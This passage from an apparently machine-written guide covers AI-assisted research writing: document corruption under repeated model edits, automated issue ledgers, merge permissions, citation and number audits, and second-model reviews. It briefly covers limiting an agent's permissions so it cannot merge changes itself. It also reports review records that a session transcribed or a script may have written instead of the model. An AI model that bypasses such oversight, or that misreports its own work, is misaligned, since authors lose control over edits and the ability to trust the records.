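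In this demonstration, the model pushed its changes and closed the first issue itself, and Goldsmith-Pinkham used no pull requests. He thinks that research teams should eventually adopt them but that issues alone bring most of the benefit. That may be true of an analysis its author will examine anyway. The case for approving each change is stronger when a model repeatedly edits a long text.

### What repeated editing does to a document

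In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how well models preserve documents over a long series of unchecked edits. Their test, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from the internet and covers 52 professional document types, including accounting ledgers, crystallography files, recipes and fiction. Each editing task is paired with its reverse, so a perfect model would end up with the original document. For example, the model splits an organisation's ledger into a file for each expense category, then merges the files back into a single ledger in date order.

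Each instruction goes to the model in a new conversation, together with related documents that it doesn't need. The researchers chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and scored the result after each one:

RS@k = sim(*s*, *ŝ*),

where *s* is the original document, *ŝ* is the document after *k* edits, and *sim* is 1 when the two have the same content. Each kind of document has its own scoring program. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% and the tips for 20%. Reordering the ingredients costs nothing, while turning 200 grams of butter into 800 costs a lot.

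All 19 models lost content. The table gives results for six of them as percentages. The last column shows how many runs included at least one round trip with a drop of 10 points or more.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2 |
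| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4 |

The paper's headline figure is that the best models corrupt 25% of a document. This is the top three models' average loss of points on these scoring programs, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

Severe failures account for about 80% of the total damage, and many of the round trips between them come back almost perfect, so an author who finds the first few diffs clean can't assume the next one will be. Weaker models mostly lose content, which an author may notice because the document gets shorter. Stronger models mostly alter it, and a changed value is very hard to see without a diff when the document is the right length.

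Scores were lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000, about the length of a full paper. Tasks that restructure a whole document, such as splitting and merging, were also harder than local ones. Giving the model one section at a time and asking for specific changes therefore seems sensible, although Laban and colleagues tested neither as a remedy.

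The four models tested did worse with basic tools for reading and writing files and running code than without them. After 20 edits, the difference was 6 points on average and 3 points for GPT-5.4. The models often rewrote whole files, which editing tools should make unnecessary by letting them search and replace.

The paper drew enough attention that the researchers published clarifications. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of work with little human checking between steps, not a measure of whether users get what they want. The tool set-up was simple, and the researchers expect commercial systems to reduce the damage with checking loops and specialised tools, but they give no measurements of such systems. They also note that Python code lost less than 1% on average, compared with 19% to 34%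 across all domains for strong models.

These results are dated. The newest models tested include GPT-5.4, from March 2026, but not Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or anything released later. Newer models probably do better, since the GPT family's score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months, but nobody seems to have published results for them on this test. *WordEval* (2026) measures a related skill, how accurately eight agent systems carry out edits in Word files. Many struggled with single operations, and even the best scored lower when it had to combine several edits in one document. Its documents are artificial and its scores aren't comparable with the results above, so we can't use them to update the 25% figure.

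A diff would have shown this damage as it happened. Git compares the two versions of the file and does not rely on the model's description of its edits, so every altered line appears, whether or not anyone asked for the change. But DELEGATE-52 did not test whether a person would spot the one bad line among the good ones.

### An automated issue list: PaperJury

*PaperJury* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that finds, judges and fixes problems in computer science papers before submission. It is meant for papers written by people. Language models read, judge and rewrite, while ordinary code keeps the list of issues, counts the votes, applies the edits and decides when to stop. The tasks are split this way because a model that has proposed a change is a poor judge of whether the work is finished.

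Normally three model reviewers read the full paper, and the system merges their complaints into a permanent ledger that keeps each issue's identity, evidence and history from one round to the next. When a major issue is open to dispute, one model defends the paper using the whole manuscript, and a jury of models judges the passages concerned. Every issue ends up classified as invalid, valid and fixable, or needing the author. The last category covers valid complaints that rewording can't fix, such as a missing experiment.

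The system edits the text only for issues that are valid and fixable. Before the first edit, it lists the paper's central claims, which no edit may change without notice. It ties each fix to a particular passage, then checks that the edit stayed inside that passage, that cross-references still work and that the file still compiles. It also checks the meaning of riskier edits. It records every edit it applies and can reverse any of them.

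Wang and colleagues tested the system on 12 papers and had experts judge a sample of the results without seeing its verdicts. The experts accepted 84.7% of 98 audited issues as valid. An edit counted as unsafe if it broke any of the experts' safety criteria.

| System | Edits applied | Unsafe edits | Hours per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with no review step | 254 | 61 (24.0%) | 0.31 |
| A model that judges and stops by itself | 172 | 19 (11.0%) | 2.06 |
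| PaperJury | 161 | 4 (2.5%) | 2.47 |

PaperJury averaged 3.08 rounds and 6.76 million tokens per paper, and never reached its limit of five rounds. The checks on each edit seem to account for most of the difference in safety. They blocked 17% of the proposed edits. In a separate trial on six papers, switching the checks off raised the share of unsafe edits from 2.9% to 18.1%, and removing only the list of protected claims raised it to 11.2%.

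PaperJury's ledger was more precise than complete. The system found 63.7% of the major issues that a panel of experts had raised, so a paper could have every issue in the ledger closed and still have more than a third of its major problems. The experts also disagreed with five of the 39 dismissals they were able to judge.

The system's own developers ran this evaluation on a small set of papers from one discipline. It found only four unsafe edits, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Model-drafted papers may also be harder for the system, since they contain more invented material than the papers in the test.

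An author can adopt the protected list of claims and the label for issues that need new work without using the software. PaperJury made about 13 edits per paper without individual approval, which is few enough for an author to read every diff.

### What a merge proves

A merge records who accepted which change and when, and anyone with the project's history can recover the text from before and after. This record is reliable only if the project blocks edits that bypass a pull request, which its owner can set on GitHub, and the model cannot merge under the author's name. Matsen and Goldsmith-Pinkham both have their agents use GitHub's command-line tool, and an agent that uses it through the author's login leaves the same record as the author would. Giving the model its own account without permission to merge prevents it from merging, so the author doesn't have to rely on it to follow an instruction.

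A pull request's approval record can't show that anyone read the change carefully, because approving three hundred lines takes the same click as approving three. Matsen's group reviews pull requests formally, which he thinks is unusual, but he describes the depth of review even there as necessarily limited. Asking reviewers to note what they checked and against what (for example, "checked against Table 2") makes a real check more likely and lets co-authors repeat it.

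Merging an edit also doesn't show that the unchanged text is still correct. Suppose the abstract of the reminder paper states that reminders "cut missed appointments by about an eighth". That was a fair description of 12% but is wrong for 9%. Searching for "12" doesn't find the phrase, and because the model didn't change it, it doesn't appear in the diff that the author approved.

*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tested how often models that were asked to change one fact in a paper failed to update the other sentences that depended on it. The test used artificial machine-learning papers with a record of which sentences depended on which facts. In one paper, a dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80, so the phrase "neither tiny nor sprawling" is no longer true. The models updated almost every sentence that repeated the changed number. In 461 harder cases, where the paper only paraphrased the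 fact, the best of five systems, a Claude Opus model, updated 70.5% and the weakest updated 14.8%. Asking the Opus model to write a plan first lowered its score to 55.5%.

The papers were synthetic and another model did much of the scoring, so the exact rates may not carry over to real manuscripts. But the pattern is common in real papers. Kruthof used a model to screen 199 recent papers on language benchmarks and datasets, and it found descriptions that depend on a number in 74 of them.

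Issue 14 therefore needs reopening. Before closing an issue about a number, the author should reread the abstract, introduction and conclusion in full, because papers tend to restate their main results there in words. A model can help by listing the sentences that depend on the old figure, but that list will probably be incomplete, given Kruthof's results.

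## Checking citations, numbers and claims against their sources

A co-author found the wrong percentage in the reminder paper only because they happened to compare a sentence with a table. In a claim check, the reviewer deliberately compares each statement in the draft with any source or data file that could contradict it.

### The claim check, step by step

Suppose the paper's introduction contains the sentence "Text-message reminders reduce missed appointments [12] and cost less than phone calls [12, 13]." Checking it takes six steps:

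1. Split the sentence into statements that could each be true or false separately. This one has two, about missed appointments and about cost.
2. Attach a source to each statement. The first rests on reference 12, the second on references 12 and 13.
3. Find out whether each source exists.
4. Compare its title, authors, year and journal with the reference, to make sure it is the work named.
5. Read the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the statement as worded.
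6. Record the result with the page number, and open an issue for anything that fails.

A page number lets a co-author repeat the check without searching the whole source. skills.sh's *reference audit guide*, one of several checklists that researchers have written for AI agents, recommends recording it for every specific claim. Another, skills.sh's *Citation Claim Audit*, recommends the smallest edit that keeps the supported meaning. If reference 12 studied a single hospital, for example, the reviewer would add "in one hospital" and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

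Numbers from the author's own analysis need the same checks in a slightly different form:

| Question | For a citation | For a number from the author's data |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | A publisher or an index lists the work | The value appears in an output file |
| Is it the right one? | The title, authors, year and journal match | The value belongs to the group, measure and run that the sentence names |
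| Does it support the sentence? | A passage in the work backs the claim as worded | The result justifies words such as "substantial" or "shows" |

The 12% in Issue 14 was in the output file but belonged to the wrong group.

Tessl's *citation audit*, also a checklist for agents, advises against running the whole check on a half-written draft, because comparing citations with placeholder text wastes effort. That makes sense for step 5, which depends on the wording, but steps 3 and 4 are worth doing as soon as a reference enters the draft, before later paragraphs rely on a paper that may not exist.

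### Finding out whether a source exists

A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is invented. The title may contain a typo, or the work may be a report that academic indexes leave out. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education, began one of its searches with 904 references that seemed to cite the field's own venues but had no automatic match. Semantic Scholar, a free index of papers, returned no matching title for 239 of them. Even then, a reference counted as invented only if repeated manual searches failed and it contained demonstrably false details.

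Automated lookups leave some references for a person to check, even in a good paper. Janse van Rensburg (2025) set up an AI agent to look for every reference in several databases. It verified an average of 91.7% of the references in published PLOS papers. At that rate, a person would have to look up about four references in a list of 50 by hand, and many of those may well be real.

A successful search doesn't prove that the work exists either. Google Scholar creates entries marked "[CITATION]" for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes one such entry with 43 citations for a work that nobody ever published. The named authors had written on similar topics, which made the entry more convincing. An author checking a citation should open the work itself, or at least the publisher's page for it.

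### The audit of 111 million references

One of the largest audits of whether cited works exist is *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, from May 2026. It covers 2.5 million papers from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles. Zhao, Wang and colleagues explain the method in a supplement, *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They set aside references without a title, 18.2% of the total, and looked for the rest in three stages:

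- They searched for each title in a combined index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in spelling. This matched 95.1% of the references.
- GPT-4o-mini removed news articles, policy documents and other non-academic items from the remainder and extracted garbled titles again. After a second search, 1.54% were still unmatched.
- The team looked for these in Google Scholar. A reference counted as real if Scholar had the paper itself, or if at least three other entries cited the title.

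The minimum of three citations prevented an invented reference from counting as real just because Scholar had indexed the paper that cited it. But the invented work with 43 citations that Tay describes would have passed, which is one reason the final estimate is probably too low. The audit also compared only titles, so it would have accepted a real title with invented authors.

Some references had always gone unmatched, because of formatting errors or obscure sources. The team treated the rate before ChatGPT's release as a baseline and estimated how far the rate in each later month exceeded it, allowing for differences between the venues cited. The number of invented references in month *t* is then

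N(t) = R(t) × ε(t),

where *R(t)* is the number of references that month and *ε(t)* is the excess rate. These are the estimates for August 2025:

| Collection | Excess rate | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The total for 2025 is 146,932. The data ended in August, so the last four months are a projection from a fitted growth curve.

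This method estimates how many references are invented without identifying which ones. If 0.2% of references went unmatched before ChatGPT and 0.6% do now, about two in three of those now unmatched are probably invented. Any particular one could still be a badly formatted reference to a real book. To test the estimates, eight students searched by hand, without language models, for 100 unmatched references from each collection. The shares they judged non-existent broadly agreed with the estimates.

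A separate audit in *The Lancet* found far fewer fabricated references. Practical Neurology reports that it identified 4,046 in 2,810 biomedical papers, about half of what Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central in a single month. Much of the gap may come from which references were checked. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the *Lancet* team verified only references with a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or a PubMed number. That excluded more than a fifth of the total, and invented references seem especially likely to lack a valid identifier. The *Lancet* team counted individual cases, while the estimate by Zhao and colleagues is statistical and includes cases nobody has identified.

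#### Where they appear and who catches them

Invented references were most common in the social sciences and computer science, in papers with stronger signs of model-written text, and in papers by one author or a small team. Last authors on arXiv papers with invented references had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers.

Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This makes spot checks unreliable. If one of 50 references is invented, checking ten at random will find it only one time in five. Recognising a name doesn't help much, because the real researchers named in invented references had published 68.8% more papers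 than those named in comparable real references.

By August 2025, submissions rejected by arXiv moderators had 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of invented references got through moderation. In 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that later appeared as journal articles, an estimated 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version.

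Neither figure measures how well people detect invented references when they look for them. arXiv's moderators don't systematically check reference lists and peer reviewers seldom do, so a check that an author leaves to the archive or the journal probably won't happen. The 100 fabricated citations classified in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* came from 53 papers, each of which had passed three to five reviewers.

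### Why checking support costs the most

Comparing references with publishers' records is routine, but it finds many errors. Research Information's *The fake citation landscape* shows a reference that lists a social-work journal for a study of families in hospice care that appeared in the *Journal of Pain and Symptom Management*. About one in four references in medical articles contains an error, according to the *Lancet* audit described in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. A program can make most of these comparisons. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites a cost of a few cents per paper for automated checks against outside records.

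Deciding whether a source supports a sentence takes much longer than confirming that the source exists. Someone has to obtain the full text, which may be behind a paywall, find the passage, understand it in context and compare it with the claim. The author also has to confirm only once that a work exists, but has to check its support for every statement that cites it. The sentence about reminders has two references and needs three support checks. If the author later changes "reduce" to "greatly reduce", someone has to check reference 12 again.

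A citation can be correct in every detail even though the source contradicts the claim it is cited for. Tessl gives the example of a draft that cited *Self-Refine*, a paper in which a language model improves its work using its own feedback, for the claim that such feedback produces correlated errors. Tessl describes this as the reverse of the paper's argument. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes real citations attached to claims they don't support as more common than invented citations and harder to detect. Nobody has counted these misused citations on a comparable scale, because doing so would mean reading the sources.

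### What to leave to scripts

In *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work*, Ozaki (2026) measured how much of the checking requires a language model. The benchmark has 58 planted errors across five manuscripts, two of which are corrected versions used to count false alarms. The main test used a manuscript that broke a journal's rules for authors in 40 places. Ozaki compared 17 language models on this manuscript with a 220-line program that used only text patterns and arithmetic.

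| Method | Violations found, of 40 | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program without a model | 31 | 0 | under 0.1 seconds |
| Best language model | 36 | 1 | 722 seconds |
| Both lists combined | 40 | 1 | 722 seconds |

The model found 36 violations, but comparison with the program shows that it added only nine, since the program had already found the other 27. The program found four that the model missed, including a caption of 134 words where the journal allows 100. None of the 62 model runs detected that the tables were not numbered in the order in which the text cited them. Ozaki also concludes that only four of the 40 violations required interpreting a statement, so a better program could probably have handled the rest.

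The test provides little evidence about factual errors, because the violations were of a journal's rules, in a manuscript written for the test. It also used models small enough to run on a desktop computer, since journals may not want to send unpublished work to an outside service. The best commercial models would probably do better. Still, the results are a good reason to run scripts first and give a model only what the scripts can't settle.

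Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, describes how to make such checks compulsory. The *build*, the automated step that turns a manuscript's source files into a finished document, fails in any of these cases:

- a citation or cross-reference points to nothing
- the text cites a work that is missing from the reference list
- the list contains a work that the text never cites
- a cited page of the software's documentation is missing from the official index.

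The book can't be released until 233 automated checks pass. As long as nobody bypasses the build, these checks guarantee that the citations and the reference list match. They can't guarantee that a source supports the text, and version 1.1 lists factual errors in version 1.0. Some checks also need a person to interpret the result. Of the book's 107 web addresses, 105 opened normally, one required a login and one blocked an automated request, so neither failure meant that the page was gone.

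Scripts can also insert numbers. The source file for the reminder paper could contain a label such as "reduction_all_patients" instead of "9%", and the build would replace the label with the value from the analysis. The number in the text would then change whenever the analysis did. The author could still choose the label for the wrong group, and the phrase "about an eighth" in the abstract would not update.

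A number can also match the analysis exactly even if the analysis is faulty. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* describes an audit in which a model, working in a separate conversation, reproduced all the headline numbers. The audit also found that a program used to process the underlying data did not cover everything the researchers thought it did.

### What models can propose and people have to decide

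Models are useful for finding possible mismatches, such as a sentence that seems stronger than its source or two sections that disagree. However, some of the mismatches they report are false, and a report of no mismatches is only weak evidence that there are none. Ozaki planted ten scientific inconsistencies in another manuscript. In one, the manuscript claimed that a 200-nanosecond simulation showed the saturation of a process with a period of 2.5 milliseconds. Only one of the 17 models detected this problem, and none detected that the manuscript's own figures contradicted its claim that a property was the same in all directions.

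In describing that example, Ozaki's paper says the two times differ by nearly five orders of magnitude, but 2.5 milliseconds is 12,500 times as long as 200 nanoseconds, or just over four orders of magnitude. Claude Code drafted the paper, and Ozaki reviewed it and checked the numbers against the stored measurements. Scripts generate every number in the paper's tables, but this one is in a sentence, so a reader would have to do the division to catch the error.

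Even simple lookups are more reliable when a script does them. Ozaki gave 15 models access to Crossref, a database of publication records, and to a catalogue of journal names. Six models gave the correct abbreviation for all four journals that had one. Of the other nine, three never used the tools, and six used them but still gave wrong answers.

Wu, in *Academic Research Skills for Claude Code*, describes a March 2026 run in which repeated automated checks left many errors in a paper's references. The project is a set of instructions that lets an AI agent research and write a paper, with a person confirming each stage. An early check flagged 15 problem references, six to eight of them probably invented, and the final check reported that no earlier problem had returned. After three rounds of checking, a separate audit found problems in 21 of the 68 references (31%).

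That audit also used Claude Code with web search, so its count may contain mistakes. A "problem" could be anything from a wrong year to an invented paper. Wu describes the run as a historical record rather than a measure of current performance. Later versions look up references in Semantic Scholar, then use ordinary code to check them in four indexes, but nobody has tested these versions on the same paper.

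The project also offers an optional check of whether sources support the claims that cite them. Wu set a target of missing fewer than 15% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagging fewer than 10% of supported ones. So far, the test replaces the model with a stand-in that already has the right answers, so it shows that the software runs but not how well a model judges. Until someone publishes results with a real model, the check's verdicts are best treated as suggestions about where to look.

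A randomised study by Brodeur and colleagues (2026), which Wu summarises, gives some support for keeping people in charge. In the study, 103 teams tried to reproduce published social science findings. Teams working without AI reproduced 94% of the results, teams using ChatGPT as an assistant 91%, and teams that let ChatGPT lead only 37%. The assisted teams also found fewer major coding errors than those working without AI. Newer models may do better, and reproducing an analysis is a different task from checking a citation, but adding a model doesn't by itself make a check more thorough.

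| Check | Who does it | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Citations and reference list match | Script | The two agree, though the works may not exist |
| Title, authors, year and journal match a record | Script, then a person for anything unmatched | The work very probably exists and is the one named |
| Numbers come from the results file | Script | The text has the computed value, though the analysis may be wrong |
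| Sentences that may conflict with a source or another section | Model, with a person confirming each one | Very little, if the model reports nothing |
| Whether the source supports the claim, and how strongly | Person | One reader's judgement, which others can repeat |

A model can point to the relevant passage, but a person should read the passage itself. Soldani never checks a claim against a summary, and this rule prevented two errors. One automated summary reported that three real software features didn't exist. Another attributed a security guideline to a single agency, although two agencies had issued it with seventeen international partners.

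The hardest cases are matters of degree. Suppose reference 12 found fewer missed appointments after one hospital introduced reminders, with no comparison group. A model might well mark it as support for the claim that reminders reduce missed appointments, but a specialist would want the claim to say that reminders "were followed by fewer missed appointments". If nobody can obtain the source, the result of the check is "unverified". Soldani prints that label beside such claims rather than rewording them until they sound plausible. In a research paper, finding another source or cutting the claim usually makes more sense.

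## Using a second model as a reviewer

A claim check covers only the statements someone chose to check. A model that reviews the whole draft can find problems nobody was looking for, such as a conclusion that contradicts a table ten pages earlier. It can also miss most of the errors and flag correct sentences. How often it does either depends on the model, the material it is given and how the author words the request.

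### Setting up the review

The quickest way to get a review is to ask in the conversation that produced the draft. However, the model's context still contains the author's instructions, the abandoned versions and its own explanations, which may lead it to defend what it wrote. A fresh-session review removes this history and involves less text. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, estimates about 5,000 tokens for reviewing a short document, compared with more than 50,000 for a typical conversation that produces one. A cross-model review uses a fresh session with a different model, which has different knowledge and may be more or less capable than the one that wrote the draft.

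The author also decides what the reviewer sees. A reviewer given only the text can notice an undefined term or a missing step, as a reader could. It needs the request to tell that the draft left out a comparison the author asked for, and the results file to tell that the 12% in the reminder paper came from the wrong row. But a reviewer given the request may check whether the draft follows the instructions and overlook whether it is right.

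A reviewing model needs sources most when it checks claims about other papers. Zyskind (2026) found in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* that models overstate what related papers establish, yet identify most of these overstatements when separately prompted to check the full texts. A model reviewing citations should therefore receive the cited papers and a narrow question about each.

The reviewing model can write a free-form report or a structured list. Song's prompt lists five things to check: factual accuracy, internal consistency, whether the text would work in its intended setting, what a reader could misunderstand, and what is missing. For each problem, the reviewer has to give a location, a description, a type, a severity and a suggested fix. On the reminder paper, one entry might read: "Results, paragraph 2: the text gives a 12% reduction, but Table 2 gives 9% for all patients.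 Consistency, major." The author can check this in seconds and file it as an issue almost unchanged, whereas a remark that "the reporting of results could be more careful" doesn't identify anything to check.

Someone has to decide which of the second model's findings to act on. If the drafting model applies them all, every false alarm becomes an edit to a correct sentence. If a person accepts or rejects them one at a time, a false alarm takes only the time needed to read it, although there may be a lot to read.

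### Fresh session or same session

Song compared these options on 30 short items that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each item contained five planted errors, one for each check in the prompt. The same model then reviewed every item three times under each of four conditions, for 360 reviews.

| Review | What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 |
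|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The text | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The original request and the text | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The 1.5-point difference in F1 between a fresh session and the same session could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26), so the experiment doesn't show that a fresh session beats a single review in the original conversation. A fresh session is still a sensible default, since it takes a minute to set up. Only the repeated review was clearly worse than the fresh session (p = 0.004), so an author who wants a second review should not ask for it in the conversation that already contains the first.

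The first version of the paper made a stronger claim, based on only the first of the three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2% and the same session 25.7%. In the second run, the same session scored higher, 28.6% to 25.0%. Song later audited the records and found that 92% of the problem descriptions in the third same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. Since nobody could confirm that a model had produced them, Song excluded the run. Including it would have made the fresh session's advantage statistically significant, so the result of the main comparison depends on whether these doubtful records are counted.

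### Adding a different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the same 30 items and 150 errors and added 540 reviews by three outside models, for a total of 900. GPT-5.4 was the strongest of the three, judging by its developer's positioning. Gemini 2.5 Pro came next, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was a cheap, lightweight model. Each model reviewed the items with and without the original request. The table compares their F1 scores with those of Claude's fresh sessions.

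| Reviewer | Text only | Text and request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (new session) | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 24.0% |

No outside model's reviews differed significantly from Claude's text-only reviews. Three of the four reviewers scored higher without the request, and GPT-5.4 scored about the same either way. Song did not test these differences for the outside models, so they are a weak reason to leave out the request.

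The clearest gain came from combining two reviews. In the first run, Claude's fresh-session review matched 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4's text-only review matched 64. They had 35 in common, so together they matched

56 + 64 − 35 = 85 errors, or 56.7%.

Two fresh-session reviews by Claude matched 64, or 42.7%. The difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total by only 1.3 points, to 58.0%.

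These results don't establish that the second reviewer has to be a different model. GPT-5.4 matched as many errors in one review as Claude did in two, so the mixed pair may have done better simply because it included a stronger reviewer. On the 29 items where both of GPT-5.4's reviews succeeded, those two reviews together matched 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair matched 82, a difference that could be due to chance. If the drafting model is the strongest available, adding a review from a weaker model may help less than these figures suggest.

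The type of text also seemed to matter. On code, Claude's fresh sessions had the highest F1, at 40.7%. On tutorials, the closest of the three types of text to a research paper, every outside condition scored higher (30.1% to 42.1%) than every Claude condition (17.4% to 24.5%).

#### Weaknesses of the two experiments

Both papers are single-author preprints without formal peer review, and the evidence has several gaps:

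- The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw model output, because the session that ran the reviews transcribed them into files. Song treats the remaining runs as unverified.
- A program decided which findings matched a planted error, and nobody audited its decisions by hand. A finding with the right line number earned credit even if it described a different problem. A finding that identified a real defect nobody had planted counted as a false alarm.
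- The program looked for Korean keywords, but in the first run Claude wrote 20 of its 30 fresh-session reviews in English. This may have lowered Claude's score, perhaps most on tutorials, where a reviewer is more likely to name a section than a line.
- Claude planted the errors as well as writing and reviewing the items.
- The items were code, tutorials and scripts, so the reviewers had no data to compare with the text and no argument to follow over twenty pages.

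The absolute scores therefore mean little for research papers. The comparison between pairs of reviews is more useful, but someone else needs to repeat it on real manuscripts.

Outside reviewers may also add false alarms that come from gaps in their knowledge. By a rough keyword count, these made up 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms in the records, and most described a tool or feature connected with Claude as non-existent. An author writing about recent software can expect similar objections. The severity labels were little help in sorting good findings from bad, since the outside models marked 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 55% of their false alarms.

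Song used fresh sessions to review the first paper. One session found 15 errors in the draft, including disagreements between the abstract and the results tables. A later session focused on the references found invented or incorrect author names in seven of the 15 entries, and three cited works with no entry. The general review had missed all of these. Even after both sessions, the first published version attributed figures to another paper that did not contain them. Song found this mistake only when checking every citation against its source.

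### How many errors reviewers find in real papers

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, as reviewers of 55 manuscripts submitted to ICLR 2026. The manuscripts contained 145 planted errors, each of which contradicted something left elsewhere in the paper. For example, one abstract claimed a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results gave 2.25. The models reviewed each manuscript three times in each condition, and a finding counted only if it identified both the location and the nature of the error.

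With an ordinary request for a review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. Adding an instruction to compare the abstract with the results, and the descriptions of figures with the figures, raised this to 22.2%. The typical failures were:

- Neither model detected a reversed trend, such as accuracy falling with depth when the tables showed it rising, in response to the ordinary request.
- Qwen caught only about 1% of contradictory numbers when it had the text alone, and Pixtral caught 36%.
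- Giving the models the figures lowered detection and raised the scores they awarded.
- Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the model had never received.

The models gave average scores of 7.0 to 8.1 to every group of papers, including those that human reviewers had rejected with an average of 3.4, so a high score shouldn't reassure an author. Pixtral also judged whether each review had found the errors, but Alharbi rechecked 63 of its decisions and agreed with 92% of them.

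Both models are well behind the current leaders, so the 12.1% is out of date as a measure of what a reviewer can find. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave them to newer models. They compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with a 978-line prompt that set out what to check and how. These are the shares of errors found in the astrophysics papers:

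| Model | One-sentence request | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. The detailed prompt helped Claude and Gemini a lot but barely helped GPT-5.5. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt found 81.1% of the errors. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10% on clean copies, and mathematics was the main source of false alarms.

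In astrophysics, the models were weakest at checking citations. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 found about 80% of numerical errors but only 18% of misrepresented citations. The team's own system, Skepthical, which has to retrieve and read the cited papers, found 47% of the misrepresented citations. It did not have this lead in machine learning, where the other models seemed to have learned the literature better. Tools also helped with numerical errors in astrophysics, where Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% when it only read the papers and 91% when it could also run code.

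Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it. GPT-5.5 found the most, 71, for about 30 cents per paper. All the systems together, including two commercial reviewing services, found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration and a statement that the authors had reported every measure, and no system noted that either was missing.

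GPT-5.5 also produced 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, or 51 for every seven planted errors it caught. Some of the other comments presumably describe real flaws in the original papers, but Litvak did not check them, so it is unknown how many were worth reading. Running the same general-purpose model three times found no additional errors.

A reviewer can also notice an error and fail to report it. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a system that investigates a paper and keeps a log before writing its review. In a test on 115 papers with one planted error each, its reviews mentioned 27% of the errors. Some of the others appeared in the log but not in the review. Asking the reviewer for every finding, rather than a summary of the main ones, should get some of these errors reported.

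### What 45 scientists thought of AI reviews

Tests with planted errors measure what reviewers miss, but not whether their other criticisms are any good. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had the submitted manuscript, any supplementary files and code, and web search. The scientists spent 469 hours deciding whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

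| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human in the last column was statistically significant. The models could make at most five points per paper, while the human reviews averaged about nine. Kim and colleagues consider this limit a stricter bar for the models. It may also have helped them, because a reviewer limited to five will probably leave out minor points such as typos.

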